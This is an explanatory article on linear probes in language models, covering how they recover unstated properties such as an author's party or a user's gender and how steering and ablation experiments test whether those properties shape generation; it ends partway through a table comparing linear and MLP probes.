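# Linear probes for implicit text properties, and how to test whether those properties shape what a language model generates

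## Activations, linear probes and sampling

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information about the input can be recovered from them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are now a common target because a probe can often recover facts that a text never states, such as its author's political party. Such a result shows only that an outside observer can recover the information. The claim that the same numbers also influence what the model writes next goes further and is more disputed. Testing it requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a text to its next word.

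### From a context to the next token

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that takes a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for". In their example "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program samples from this distribution. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it lies between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on up the scale. It appends the chosen word to the context and runs the model again, and now "the" has probability 0.77. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

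Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small shift in probability early on can change the rest of the answer. The same model with the same context may also produce "all" on one run and "the" on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of whether a change affected the output. An experimenter has to compare whole distributions or a large number of samples.

Between the context and the distribution lies a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes two updates. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each token position separately. The layer adds both to the vector it received:

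new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector, h. Activations are all the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the term interchangeably with "representations". Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its residual-stream vectors holds 4,096 numbers.

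After the last layer, the model rescales h at the final token and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token i in the vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The context affects the next token only through these activation vectors. As Jurafsky and Martin note, a prompt does not alter the model's weights; only the context and the activations change. So if a model answers two users differently for reasons other than chance, the activations must have differed, though not necessarily in the part that a probe measures. Because each layer adds its output to these vectors, researchers can easily run experiments by adding a vector of their own, which reaches later layers in the same way.

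### Properties that a text does not state

An implicit text property is a fact about a text or its source that is not stated in the text but can be inferred from it. Most of what follows uses three examples.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) studied the political party of a tweet's author, using 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. Party is a property of the author, and its label comes from the public record, so the text of a tweet may not reflect it. For example, Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" tweets don't indicate his party.

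In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the gender of a chatbot's user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older Meta model whose residual stream has 5,120 numbers. They had no suitable labeled human conversations, so they used language models to write 2,400 conversations, each with a male or female user. GPT-4's guesses of the user's gender from these conversations matched the assigned labels 93% of the time. The prompt they quote asks for a conversation that reflects the user's gender but doesn't forbid the user from stating it, so the gender may not be implicit in every conversation.

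Sentiment is a property of the text itself. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used templated sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." This wording almost states that the review is positive, so sentiment is a borderline case of an implicit property. Its advantage is that anyone can check the label by reading the text.

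What counts as an influence on the output depends on whether the model is continuing a text or answering a user. If it continues a tweet, it is still writing the author's words, so the influence of a represented party would appear as more wording typical of that party. If it answers a user, it is writing a reply, so the influence of a represented gender would appear as, for example, different advice on how to style one's hair for a formal event. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user, such as that someone who describes lifting heavy weights at the gym is a man. Tam moves between the two cases rather quickly, since the labels in that study concern authors but the conclusions concern how models encode information about their users.

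### The probe

The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of already trained image classifiers, which they left unchanged. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model, each used to test whether information about some factor is present there. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the basic idea slightly further back, to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors.

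For a property with two values, the probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A second function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of zero means 0.5. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

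Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. The loss for each labelled text is −ln p if the text has the property and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, while the language model stays fixed. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

An example small enough to do by hand has activation vectors of two numbers instead of 4,096, and four tweets:

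| Tweet | Party | h | Score after one step | p (Republican) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Republican | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | Republican | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| C | Democrat | (2, 3) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| D | Democrat | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Neither number sorts the parties by itself. In the first position, for instance, the Republicans have 3 and 1 and the Democrats 2 and 0. Start with w = (0, 0) and b = 0. Every tweet then has p = 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Let y be 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. A step of gradient descent (of size 1) adds (y − p)h to w for each tweet:

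0.5·(3, 1) + 0.5·(1, 0) − 0.5·(2, 3) − 0.5·(0, 1) = (1, −1.5)

The corresponding changes to b cancel out, so b stays at zero. Tweet A now scores 3·1 − 1·1.5 = 1.5. All four tweets fall on the correct side of zero, and the average loss drops to about 0.20. This first step equals the mean difference, the average Republican vector minus the average Democratic one. The mean difference is an alternative choice of direction, and later steps turn away from it. Because a line separates these four tweets perfectly, training could keep lowering the loss by increasing the weights without limit. Chen and colleagues, like most researchers, prevent this with L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights.

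### Scoring the probe

A probe's accuracy on the texts used to fit it means very little. A linear classifier with d weights can sort d texts perfectly under any labels, even random ones, as long as the texts' vectors are linearly independent. Chen and colleagues fitted their gender probe on 80% of 2,400 conversations, which is 1,920 texts against 5,120 weights, so without the penalty it could have fitted random labels. Accuracy on held-out texts is more informative. On the remaining 480 conversations, the probe at the best layer reached 0.94, though this is slightly inflated because the layer was chosen by its score on those same conversations. Cross-validation is a more thorough version of this check, in which each portion of the data is held out in turn.

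Accuracy is the share of texts on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose the toy probe gives two new Republican tweets scores of 2 and −0.5, and two new Democratic tweets scores of 0.5 and −2. Two of the four tweets are on the correct side of zero, so accuracy is 50%. The Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four Republican–Democrat pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

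The difference between AUROC and accuracy matters for reading Tam's results. Her probes on Llama 3.1 8B start near chance, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, pass 0.92 by layer 14, and reach 0.945. At layer 18, where she later intervenes, the more conservative cross-validated figure is 0.935. When she asked the model for the party of a tweet's author, it answered correctly only 64.4% of the time. Tam points out that tweets without any partisan signal lower accuracy more than AUROC, and a rough calculation supports this. If a third of the tweets carried no signal, and a probe ranked the others perfectly and placed those without signal in the middle, its AUROC would be about 0.945 and its accuracy about 83%. In that case, the choice of measure would explain about 11 of the 30 points between 0.945 and 64.4%, and the rest would be a real difference between what the activations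 contain and what the model answers.

Scores also depend heavily on the texts. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report that sentiment probes on the middle layers of three Llama models reached about 90% accuracy on held-out movie reviews. User demographics seem much harder to probe outside synthetic conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on a Gemma model beat simple baselines for most attributes in the later layers, but their macro F1 generally stayed below 0.3. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common groups equally. The models, groups and measures differ from those of Chen and colleagues, so this result does not refute their 0.94, but it is a reason not to treat that score as typical. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues more generally that a raw probe score cannot be interpreted without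 knowing how well the input text alone predicts the property.

### Measuring a change in the output

Output needs a measure too. Suppose that after "This movie is" a model could produce only "great", with probability 0.8, or "terrible", with 0.2, and that some intervention on the activations moves both to 0.5. The usual summary of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original distribution P and a new one Q,

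KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

which here gives 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Identical distributions give zero, and a move from 0.80 to only 0.79 gives about 0.0003. The order matters: with P and Q exchanged, the first example comes to 0.223. In a real model the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

KL divergence measures only the size of the change in the prediction, so a shift towards gloomier adjectives and a shift towards broken grammar can have the same value. Experimenters therefore also need a measure specific to the property. Tigges and colleagues use the difference between the logits of suitable positive and negative words, which in the example falls from ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to zero.

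### Present or used

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and its representation is used if changing only that representation changes the model's output distribution. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, so a successful probe shows that activations correlate with labels but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. Tam interprets the gap between her probe and the model's stated answers as evidence that the model uses party implicitly, in its framing and tone. The gap alone is equally consistent with the activations containing information about party that doesn't affect the output.

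*It's How You Ask* (2026) gives a small example of a property that a probe can decode but that doesn't affect what the model generates. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with an accuracy of 0.717, but changing the name had no effect on the model's outputs. Whether the writing style was associated with men or women could be decoded with an accuracy above 0.975, even among messages with names of one gender, and style did affect the outputs. This effect is incomplete evidence that the model uses the direction that a style probe finds, because rewriting a message in another style also changes a great deal else in the activations.

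A probe can show that information about a property is present in a model's activations, but no probe score can establish whether the model uses that information to generate the next word. There are reasons to expect that it does and reasons to doubt it.

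## Why a readable property might or might not shape the next word

The main reason to expect that a model uses what a probe can read comes from probability theory. Different authors continue the same sentence differently, so a good prediction depends on who is likely to be writing. Let z stand for the unstated property, such as the author's party. Then

P(next | context) = Σ_z P(next | z, context) · P(z | context)

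The sum runs over the possible values of z and weights the prediction for each kind of author by the probability that this kind of author wrote the context.

Suppose there are only two authors, A and B, and a certain word has probability 0.02 under A and 0.10 under B. If the context makes A 90% likely, the word's probability is 0.9·0.02 + 0.1·0.10 = 0.028. If it makes B 90% likely, the probability is 0.092. A model that always treated the two authors as equally likely would predict 0.06 in both cases. A short text can be enough to reach 90%. Starting from even odds, two independent words that are each three times as common in A's writing make the odds nine to one in favor of A. If the two kinds of context are equally common, the better predictions reduce the average loss by about 0.01 for this word alone, which is a small amount, but the model makes a prediction at every token.

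### Models that infer an author

Following this reasoning, Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms an approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context. The paper also claims that this representation then influences what the model generates.

Andreas's demonstration uses an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten propositions that its author believes, with no label for the author. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 of these articles. (An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a single hidden state from one token to the next.) A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth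 token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, which is about the best possible. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will take the first five propositions from a single set one time in 16, and can't then be distinguished from an author who believes only that set. The maximum accuracy is therefore 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or 97.9%.

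Andreas then started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles, and it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. This shows that the hidden state controls the output, but it is weaker evidence about the part that the probe reads. An LSTM carries forward only its hidden state, so replacing that state replaces everything the network has retained. A transformer keeps a vector for every token at every layer, so no single vector holds everything it has retained. Andreas also cites a narrower intervention on an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One of the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at its maximum or minimum controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

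Large models can infer a lot about real authors. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. Larger models did better, with Llama 2 rising from 51% at 7 billion parameters to 66% at 70 billion. After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4 still matched the location label about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The labels came from people reading the same users' comments, so these scores measure agreement with careful human readers.

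*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 LessWrong post, compared GPT-3.5's guesses about dating-site users with what those users had stated about themselves. From about 300 words of a profile's essays, the model got the writer's gender right 86% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its probabilities for age were slightly worse than the population shares. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4 agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats the ability to infer personal attributes from text as well established, even though it studies how six frontier models misjudge an author's age.

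All of these experiments instruct the model to infer the author's attributes, so the attribute becomes part of the text the model has to predict. A correct answer shows that the model can infer an author's gender when asked, but not whether it does so when it is only continuing the essay.

### What training rewards

The mixture formula is true of any correct distribution, however a model computes it. One model might estimate the probability that A is the author and then mix the two predictions. Another might link each telltale word in the context directly to the score of each affected word, without representing the author. If both output 0.028 and 0.092 in the right contexts, they have the same loss.

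The model with the intermediate step needs fewer connections. Linking each of 1,000 telltale words directly to each of 1,000 affected words would take a million connections, while linking them through a shared author variable would take only 2,000. This is a good reason to expect such variables in a network with limited capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular property has one, or has only one.

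*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem for the last step of a model, where each token's score is the product of a context vector and a token vector. It proves that if models have identical output distributions, the parts of these vectors that affect the products must match up to an invertible linear transformation, while the rest can differ freely. Under suitable conditions, a linear property in the part that affects the products therefore holds in all of the equivalent models or in none. One example is whether a text is in English, as shown by the model's "yes" or "no" when that question follows the text. However, a probe may be reading the part that can differ freely. The theorems also treat a model as an arbitrary function, so they don't account for any tendency of gradient descent to favor some solutions over others.

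Experiments on small networks help with that question. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained transformers on artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, in the manner of "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Whether a sequence is truthful is then a hidden property of its source. A model that works it out from the first pair can predict the second attribute better, and when there are many possible attributes the saving in loss is

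H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This gain is one bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even at 0.99, the network developed a representation of truthfulness. It memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe quite suddenly became able to separate true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the memorized answer after a false statement. When every sequence was true, leaving nothing to gain, the trained network developed no such representation.

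Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how this readable property, whether an attribute is correct, affects the output in a simplified version of the network. Parts of the activation vector cancel out when the attribute is correct, so the vector is longer when the attribute is wrong. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, which shrinks the scores after a false statement and flattens the next-word distribution.

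They found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, though not the full mechanism. Putting two false sentences before a fact, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. This is the best evidence here that ordinary training can produce what the mixture argument predicts, although truthfulness may be a favourable case because it bears directly on the next word, which an author's age often does not.

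### Why a property might lie along a direction

Even a model that represents z need not do so in a form that a linear probe can read. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of why so many concepts turn out to be linear. In their model, each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. If f is the context's vector and g(i) is the vector of token i, the softmax gives

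ln[P(king) / P(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

Now suppose that the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then "man" and "woman" have the same odds as "king" and "queen", and

f · (g(king) − g(queen)) = f · (g(man) − g(woman))

for every context that leaves gender open. Two differences that have the same product with all of these context vectors must be identical within the space that the vectors span. Within that space, gender is a single direction.

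Equal odds are a strong assumption, but Jiang and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't need it. When the context settles the gender, words of the wrong gender should have a probability near zero, which requires a very large product. Gradient descent then behaves much as it does when it fits a probe to perfectly separable texts. The weights keep growing, and the differences for one concept increasingly align. The proof covers only a simplified part of training. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences was at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 2, the directions for contexts and those for tokens were only partly aligned.

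In this theory, a concept is represented linearly because it affects the probabilities of the next token, so a direction that a probe can read would also be one the model uses to predict that token. But the theory assumes that every concept can be read off the next token. Gender can be read off "queen", for example, but a senator's party can't be read off "taxes". The result therefore extends to implicit properties of an author only by analogy, and it doesn't rule out that other properties are linearly readable for other reasons.

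### Other reasons why a probe can succeed

One possibility is that the property is a by-product of features that the model keeps for other purposes:

text → stored features → next word; stored features → probe score

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) takes up an observation by Marks that XORs of features are commonly readable in models. The XOR of "the author is a Republican" and "the tweet mentions football" is true when exactly one of those statements is true. It is hard to see why a model would need to know this. A linear probe also can't compute the XOR from just two numbers that represent the two features, because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0).

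Newgas trained a one-layer network on 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time, so that a linear readout could recover the AND of any two. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on which of the inputs raise their activity and which lower it. Leaving out the noise from other inputs, their activities are roughly as follows:

| Inputs | Both raise (p) | Only first raises (q) | Only second raises (r) | Both lower (s) | AND | XOR |
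|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum 4(p + s − q − r) gives AND, which the network learned to make available. But (20/3)(q + r − 2s) gives XOR from the same neurons, although training didn't require it. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts even with the first layer frozen at random values.

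Marks was worried about how probes generalize. A probe fitted only to tweets that don't mention football could learn the XOR instead of the party, and would then be wrong on every tweet that mentions it. Newgas replies that XOR requires larger weights, up to 13.3 in this example compared with 4 for a single input, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the plain feature. This is a reasonable defence of probes as detectors, at least in a toy network, but it still doesn't let us infer that the model uses a property because a probe can read it.

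Something similar can happen with ordinary properties. Garg fitted a classifier to the synthetic conversations of Chen and colleagues, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters. From the user's messages alone, it scored 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the attribute. All the probes that Chen and colleagues used for steering scored below this kind of baseline. If the activations only record which words occurred, a linear probe can add up these cues and make the inference about the user itself. Garg concludes that the published accuracies do not establish whether the model represents its user.

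By-products also make interventions harder to interpret. If a probe's direction is a combination of word features, adding it to the model's activations may change the output, because later layers use those features. So it matters whether the output changes in the way we would expect from the property.

A different arrangement is a common cause, such as the topic of the text:

probe score ← topic → next word

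If tweets about border security are more often Republican, the topic alone can raise the score of a probe for party and also make certain words more likely. The score and the words can then be correlated even if neither affects the other. Ravfogel and colleagues chose artificial data partly because natural text mixes truth with topic and style. When Andreas (2024) described probes for the state of a fictional world in *Language Models as World Models*, a listener asked how he knew that they detected the state and not something that co-occurs with it. He suggested controlling what the model generates as a further test. He also said that if two things always occur together, the model has no reason to represent them separately. No intervention can then isolate one of them, so the texts have to include cases where one occurs without the other.

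The opposite mistake is possible when the model holds redundant copies of the property:

text → copy 1 → next word; text → copy 2 → next word; copy 1 → probe score

A model may use a property but store more than one copy of it, in which case removing the copy that the probe found may change nothing. If a later layer responds whenever either of two copies is present, removal has no effect until both are gone, and then it has the full effect. Transformers can hold many copies because attention can fetch information from any earlier token. In the multi-layer networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, truthfulness was readable at both the first attribute and the next subject in some training runs, and only at the next subject in others.

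Finally, the information may sit where no later layer reads it:

text → unread component → probe score; text → other components → next word

Suppose the final activation vector is (2, 1, 5) and the vocabulary has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their scores are 2 and 1. Changing the 5 to −5 reverses the reading of a probe on the third number but leaves both scores unchanged. In a real model, setting the 5 to zero would change the scores, because the vector becomes shorter and the final rescaling then enlarges the other two numbers. At the last layer, the next word depends only on the final token's vector, so a probe on earlier tokens there reads numbers that cannot affect it.

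### Five claims that need different experiments

"The model uses the author's party" can therefore mean several things, and each calls for its own experiment:

| Claim about the representation | Experiment | What a positive result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | Score a probe on held-out texts, against a classifier that sees only the words | Any of the arrangements above |
| It predicts the output | Check whether continuations vary with the probe score among otherwise similar texts | A common cause that the texts don't control for |
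| It is sufficient to change the output | Add the direction during generation, against a random direction | A push unlike anything a real text produces |
| It is necessary for the output | Remove the direction and see whether the output still depends on party | Damage to something else that shares the direction |
| It carries the text's own effect | Exchange the representation between two matched texts | Other differences between the texts that move with it |

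The claims get stronger down the table because each describes more of what the model does without intervention, but they are not strictly nested. If the model holds redundant copies of a property, a direction can be sufficient to change the output without being necessary for it.

A direction can be sufficient to change the next word's probability without carrying the text's own effect. In the example with two authors, changing the text from one that suggests A to one that suggests B raises the word's probability from 0.028 to 0.092, a total effect of 0.064. A strong enough push along some direction might produce the same rise even if the model never relies on that direction. Exchanging the representation, by contrast, uses only values that a real text has produced. If the exchange alone raises the probability from 0.028 to 0.060, the representation carries half of the effect.

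Andreas's encyclopedia experiment shows that the author's type can be decoded and that the hidden state as a whole is enough to change the output. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses the same two claims, with probes and steering for 13 user attributes in three open models. Ravfogel and colleagues also address both in Llama 3 8B. Adding the average difference between true and false statements tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Their factor of 4.55 is the total effect of changing the text, and the steering result doesn't show how much of that effect passes through the added direction.

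## Building the texts and fitting the probe

Researchers have to find a representation before they can add, remove or exchange it, and they usually do this with a probe. But a probe learns whatever separates the two groups of texts it is trained on, including differences in length or topic. Those differences carry over into every later experiment that uses the probe's direction, so most of the work goes into preparing the texts.

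### Defining and labelling the property

The definition of a property has to specify whose property it is. "Gender" could mean the gender of the author, the user or somebody the user mentions, and a probe can easily mix these up. *What gives you away*, an online post about probes for chatbot users, reports that its mood probe only partly separated the user's own emotions from the emotional tone of the conversation. Party is also ambiguous, and Tam notes that her direction is whatever separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, which may not match other notions of political leaning.

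Labels from a public record, like Tam's, don't depend on how anyone reads the text. When a language model writes the texts, the label is the instruction it received, which it may not have followed. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, required two language models to agree with the intended label for two of the three properties studied, and checked 30–40% of those samples by hand. Such filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also tends to discard the subtle examples, which are the interesting ones for an implicit property.

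### Real text and model-written text

Real text contains the cues that people actually leave, along with everything that happens to accompany them. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum

h = y·v + t·u + everything else

where y is 1 if the author is a Republican, t is 1 if the tweet is about border security, and v and u are the directions for these two facts. If 70% of the Republican tweets and 30% of the Democratic ones are about border security, and everything else averages out, the mean difference is

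v + (0.7 − 0.3)·u = v + 0.4u

Adding this vector during generation would push the text towards the topic of the border as well as towards the Republican party. If both parties tweeted about the border equally often, the second term would disappear.

Templates make that balance easy because the researcher can set each attribute independently. But people rarely introduce themselves by listing their attributes, and a probe may learn the template's phrasing. Dialogues written by a language model are more varied but tend to be stereotyped, which may be one reason Garg could recover user attributes so well from Chen and colleagues' synthetic conversations using word counts alone.

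Model-written conversations also carry traces of how they were made. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) examines language models that play chatbot users, each trained on a different collection of real conversations. A classifier told pairs of these simulated users apart with 62.9% to 91.5% accuracy (chance is 50%), even when both had the same goals and talked to the same assistant. If one model wrote all the men's messages and another all the women's, a gender probe could therefore succeed by recognizing the model.

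Scores on synthetic text probably overstate performance on real users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), a system extracted user attributes from real and synthetic conversations, and human annotators rejected or were unsure about a much larger share of those from real conversations. The low scores in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also suggest this. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) predicted a text's genre from the activations of Mistral 7B with a macro F1 of 0.98 when the model had written the text, but only 0.71 for web pages. That comparison is imperfect because the web pages came in eight genres instead of five, and the genres were more alike.

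The number of texts matters less than their variety, at least for some properties. Checkervarty fitted probes to Gemma 3 27B with 10 to 590 synthetic examples. Probes for whether a situation is high-stakes came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 examples, but probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction lost up to 0.21 when the training set shrank from 590 to 80. For any single kind of conversation, both properties needed only about 7 to 11 examples of that kind for half of the possible gain. The properties differed in how well probes transferred between kinds. When trained on one kind of synthetic conversation and tested on the others, high-stakes probes scored 0.98 and instruction probes scored 0.80. With real samples, the scores were 0.87 and 0.59.

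Neither property is a fact about the user, but the same test is easy to run on properties that are. One could fit a gender probe on conversations about travel and score it on conversations about cooking. A much lower score on cooking would mean that the training data should cover more topics, and that adding more travel conversations won't help much.

### Matched pairs

Pairing is the strictest way to balance the texts. Most of Checkervarty's test data for harmful replies pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores 0.5. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied human versus AI authorship of German texts by pairing human summaries of 119 textbook chapters with AI-generated summaries of the same chapters.

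Two texts on the same topic can still use different words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. This is far worse than guessing because the probes now usually ranked harmless requests above malicious ones, using other cues that pointed in the wrong direction. The paper proposes training on pairs, and it tests probes on benign and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary.

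Matched pairs of texts are hard to build for implicit properties such as an author's gender or party, which show in many small cues at once. Changing one cue gives a clean comparison, but that cue may then conflict with the others. A language model can rewrite the whole text as if its author had a different gender or party, but it will add its own style. If only one text in each pair is a rewrite, the probe can learn to detect rewriting instead of the property, so it is safer to rewrite both.

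### Layer, token and fit

A text of T tokens has T activation vectors at each layer, and the probe needs one. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, defines the two usual choices:

last token: h_T

average: (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

The model has access to the whole text only at the last token. The average over all tokens includes early ones, where the model has processed just a few words, but it depends less on how the text ends.

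The probe should also read a token that comes before the output under study. To find out whether a model saw a benchmark during training, Braun reads the activations before the answer, because later ones also reflect how well the model can answer. Similarly, if a probe for a chatbot user's gender reads the model's reply, it might detect the kind of advice the model gives to women, and a correlation between its score and the advice would then be unsurprising.

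Tam intervened at layer 18 of 32, although the deepest layer gave the highest AUROC. A change at the last layer would leave no later layers to respond to it, and the party direction had only just become stable at layer 14. Laubrock compared all models at two-thirds of their depth, which avoided the inflated score that comes from picking the best layer.

Searching many layers and components can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistical methods of the time showed emotional responses in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Across the model's layers and components, some activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 movie-review sentences at p < 0.05. About one test in 20 will reach that threshold by chance, and a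 standard correction for multiple comparisons removes such results.

The last decision is how to fit the direction. At layer 18, Tam's mean difference reached an AUROC of only 0.715, compared with 0.945 for her logistic regression. This gap can arise whether the model represents party along one dimension or several, though Tam takes it as a sign of several. To see how one dimension can produce it, suppose h has two numbers, y + n and n, where y is the party and n is unrelated noise. The mean difference is (1, 0), which gives the noisy score y + n, while a probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which give exactly y.

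### What the checks rule out

The simplest check is to train a classifier on the words alone. On chat messages cut to 25 words, Laubrock's probes told human from AI authors with a median sensitivity that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. A classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.89, and a probe on the average of the input word vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached about 0.85. As with Garg's word counts, these results leave open whether the models had inferred who wrote the messages.

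A small lead over the word counter means little without error bars on both. When Braun subtracted a surface baseline from the probe's accuracy, his estimate of the baseline varied more than the random fluctuations he was testing the result against. Accounting for that variation raised his one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

Sometimes a confound lines up so closely with the property that no correction can separate them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, with one benchmark for each type. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed the effects of benchmark, number of answer options and response length. But because each type had its own benchmark, removing the effects of benchmark also removed any signal for the type of reasoning. These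 texts therefore cannot show whether the model distinguishes type of reasoning from benchmark.

Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. The random model still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can use it to count words. In *SAEBench* (2025), residual-stream probes reached 94% on a trained model and 84% on a random one, so what the model learned in training can explain only the ten-point difference. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also used this control, and their genre probes did better on the trained model with both kinds of text.

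Splitting the data by author rules out a different shortcut. A probe could learn a senator's favourite slogans and hashtags, recognize the senator in new tweets, and get the party right without learning anything general about party. Tam used five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping all of a member's tweets in the same fold, so her AUROC may partly reflect this shortcut. The effect may be small, since the word-frequency classifier's score hardly changed when Laubrock held out whole authors.

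Finally, a probe may be flexible enough to learn almost any labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the probe a second task with random labels. Their main task was to identify parts of speech. For the control task, they drew one random tag for every word in the vocabulary, so that "love", say, always had tag 17, whatever the sentence. No fact about language predicts these tags, and a probe can only get them right by memorizing which word has which tag. They then defined

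selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, on a language model called ELMo:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
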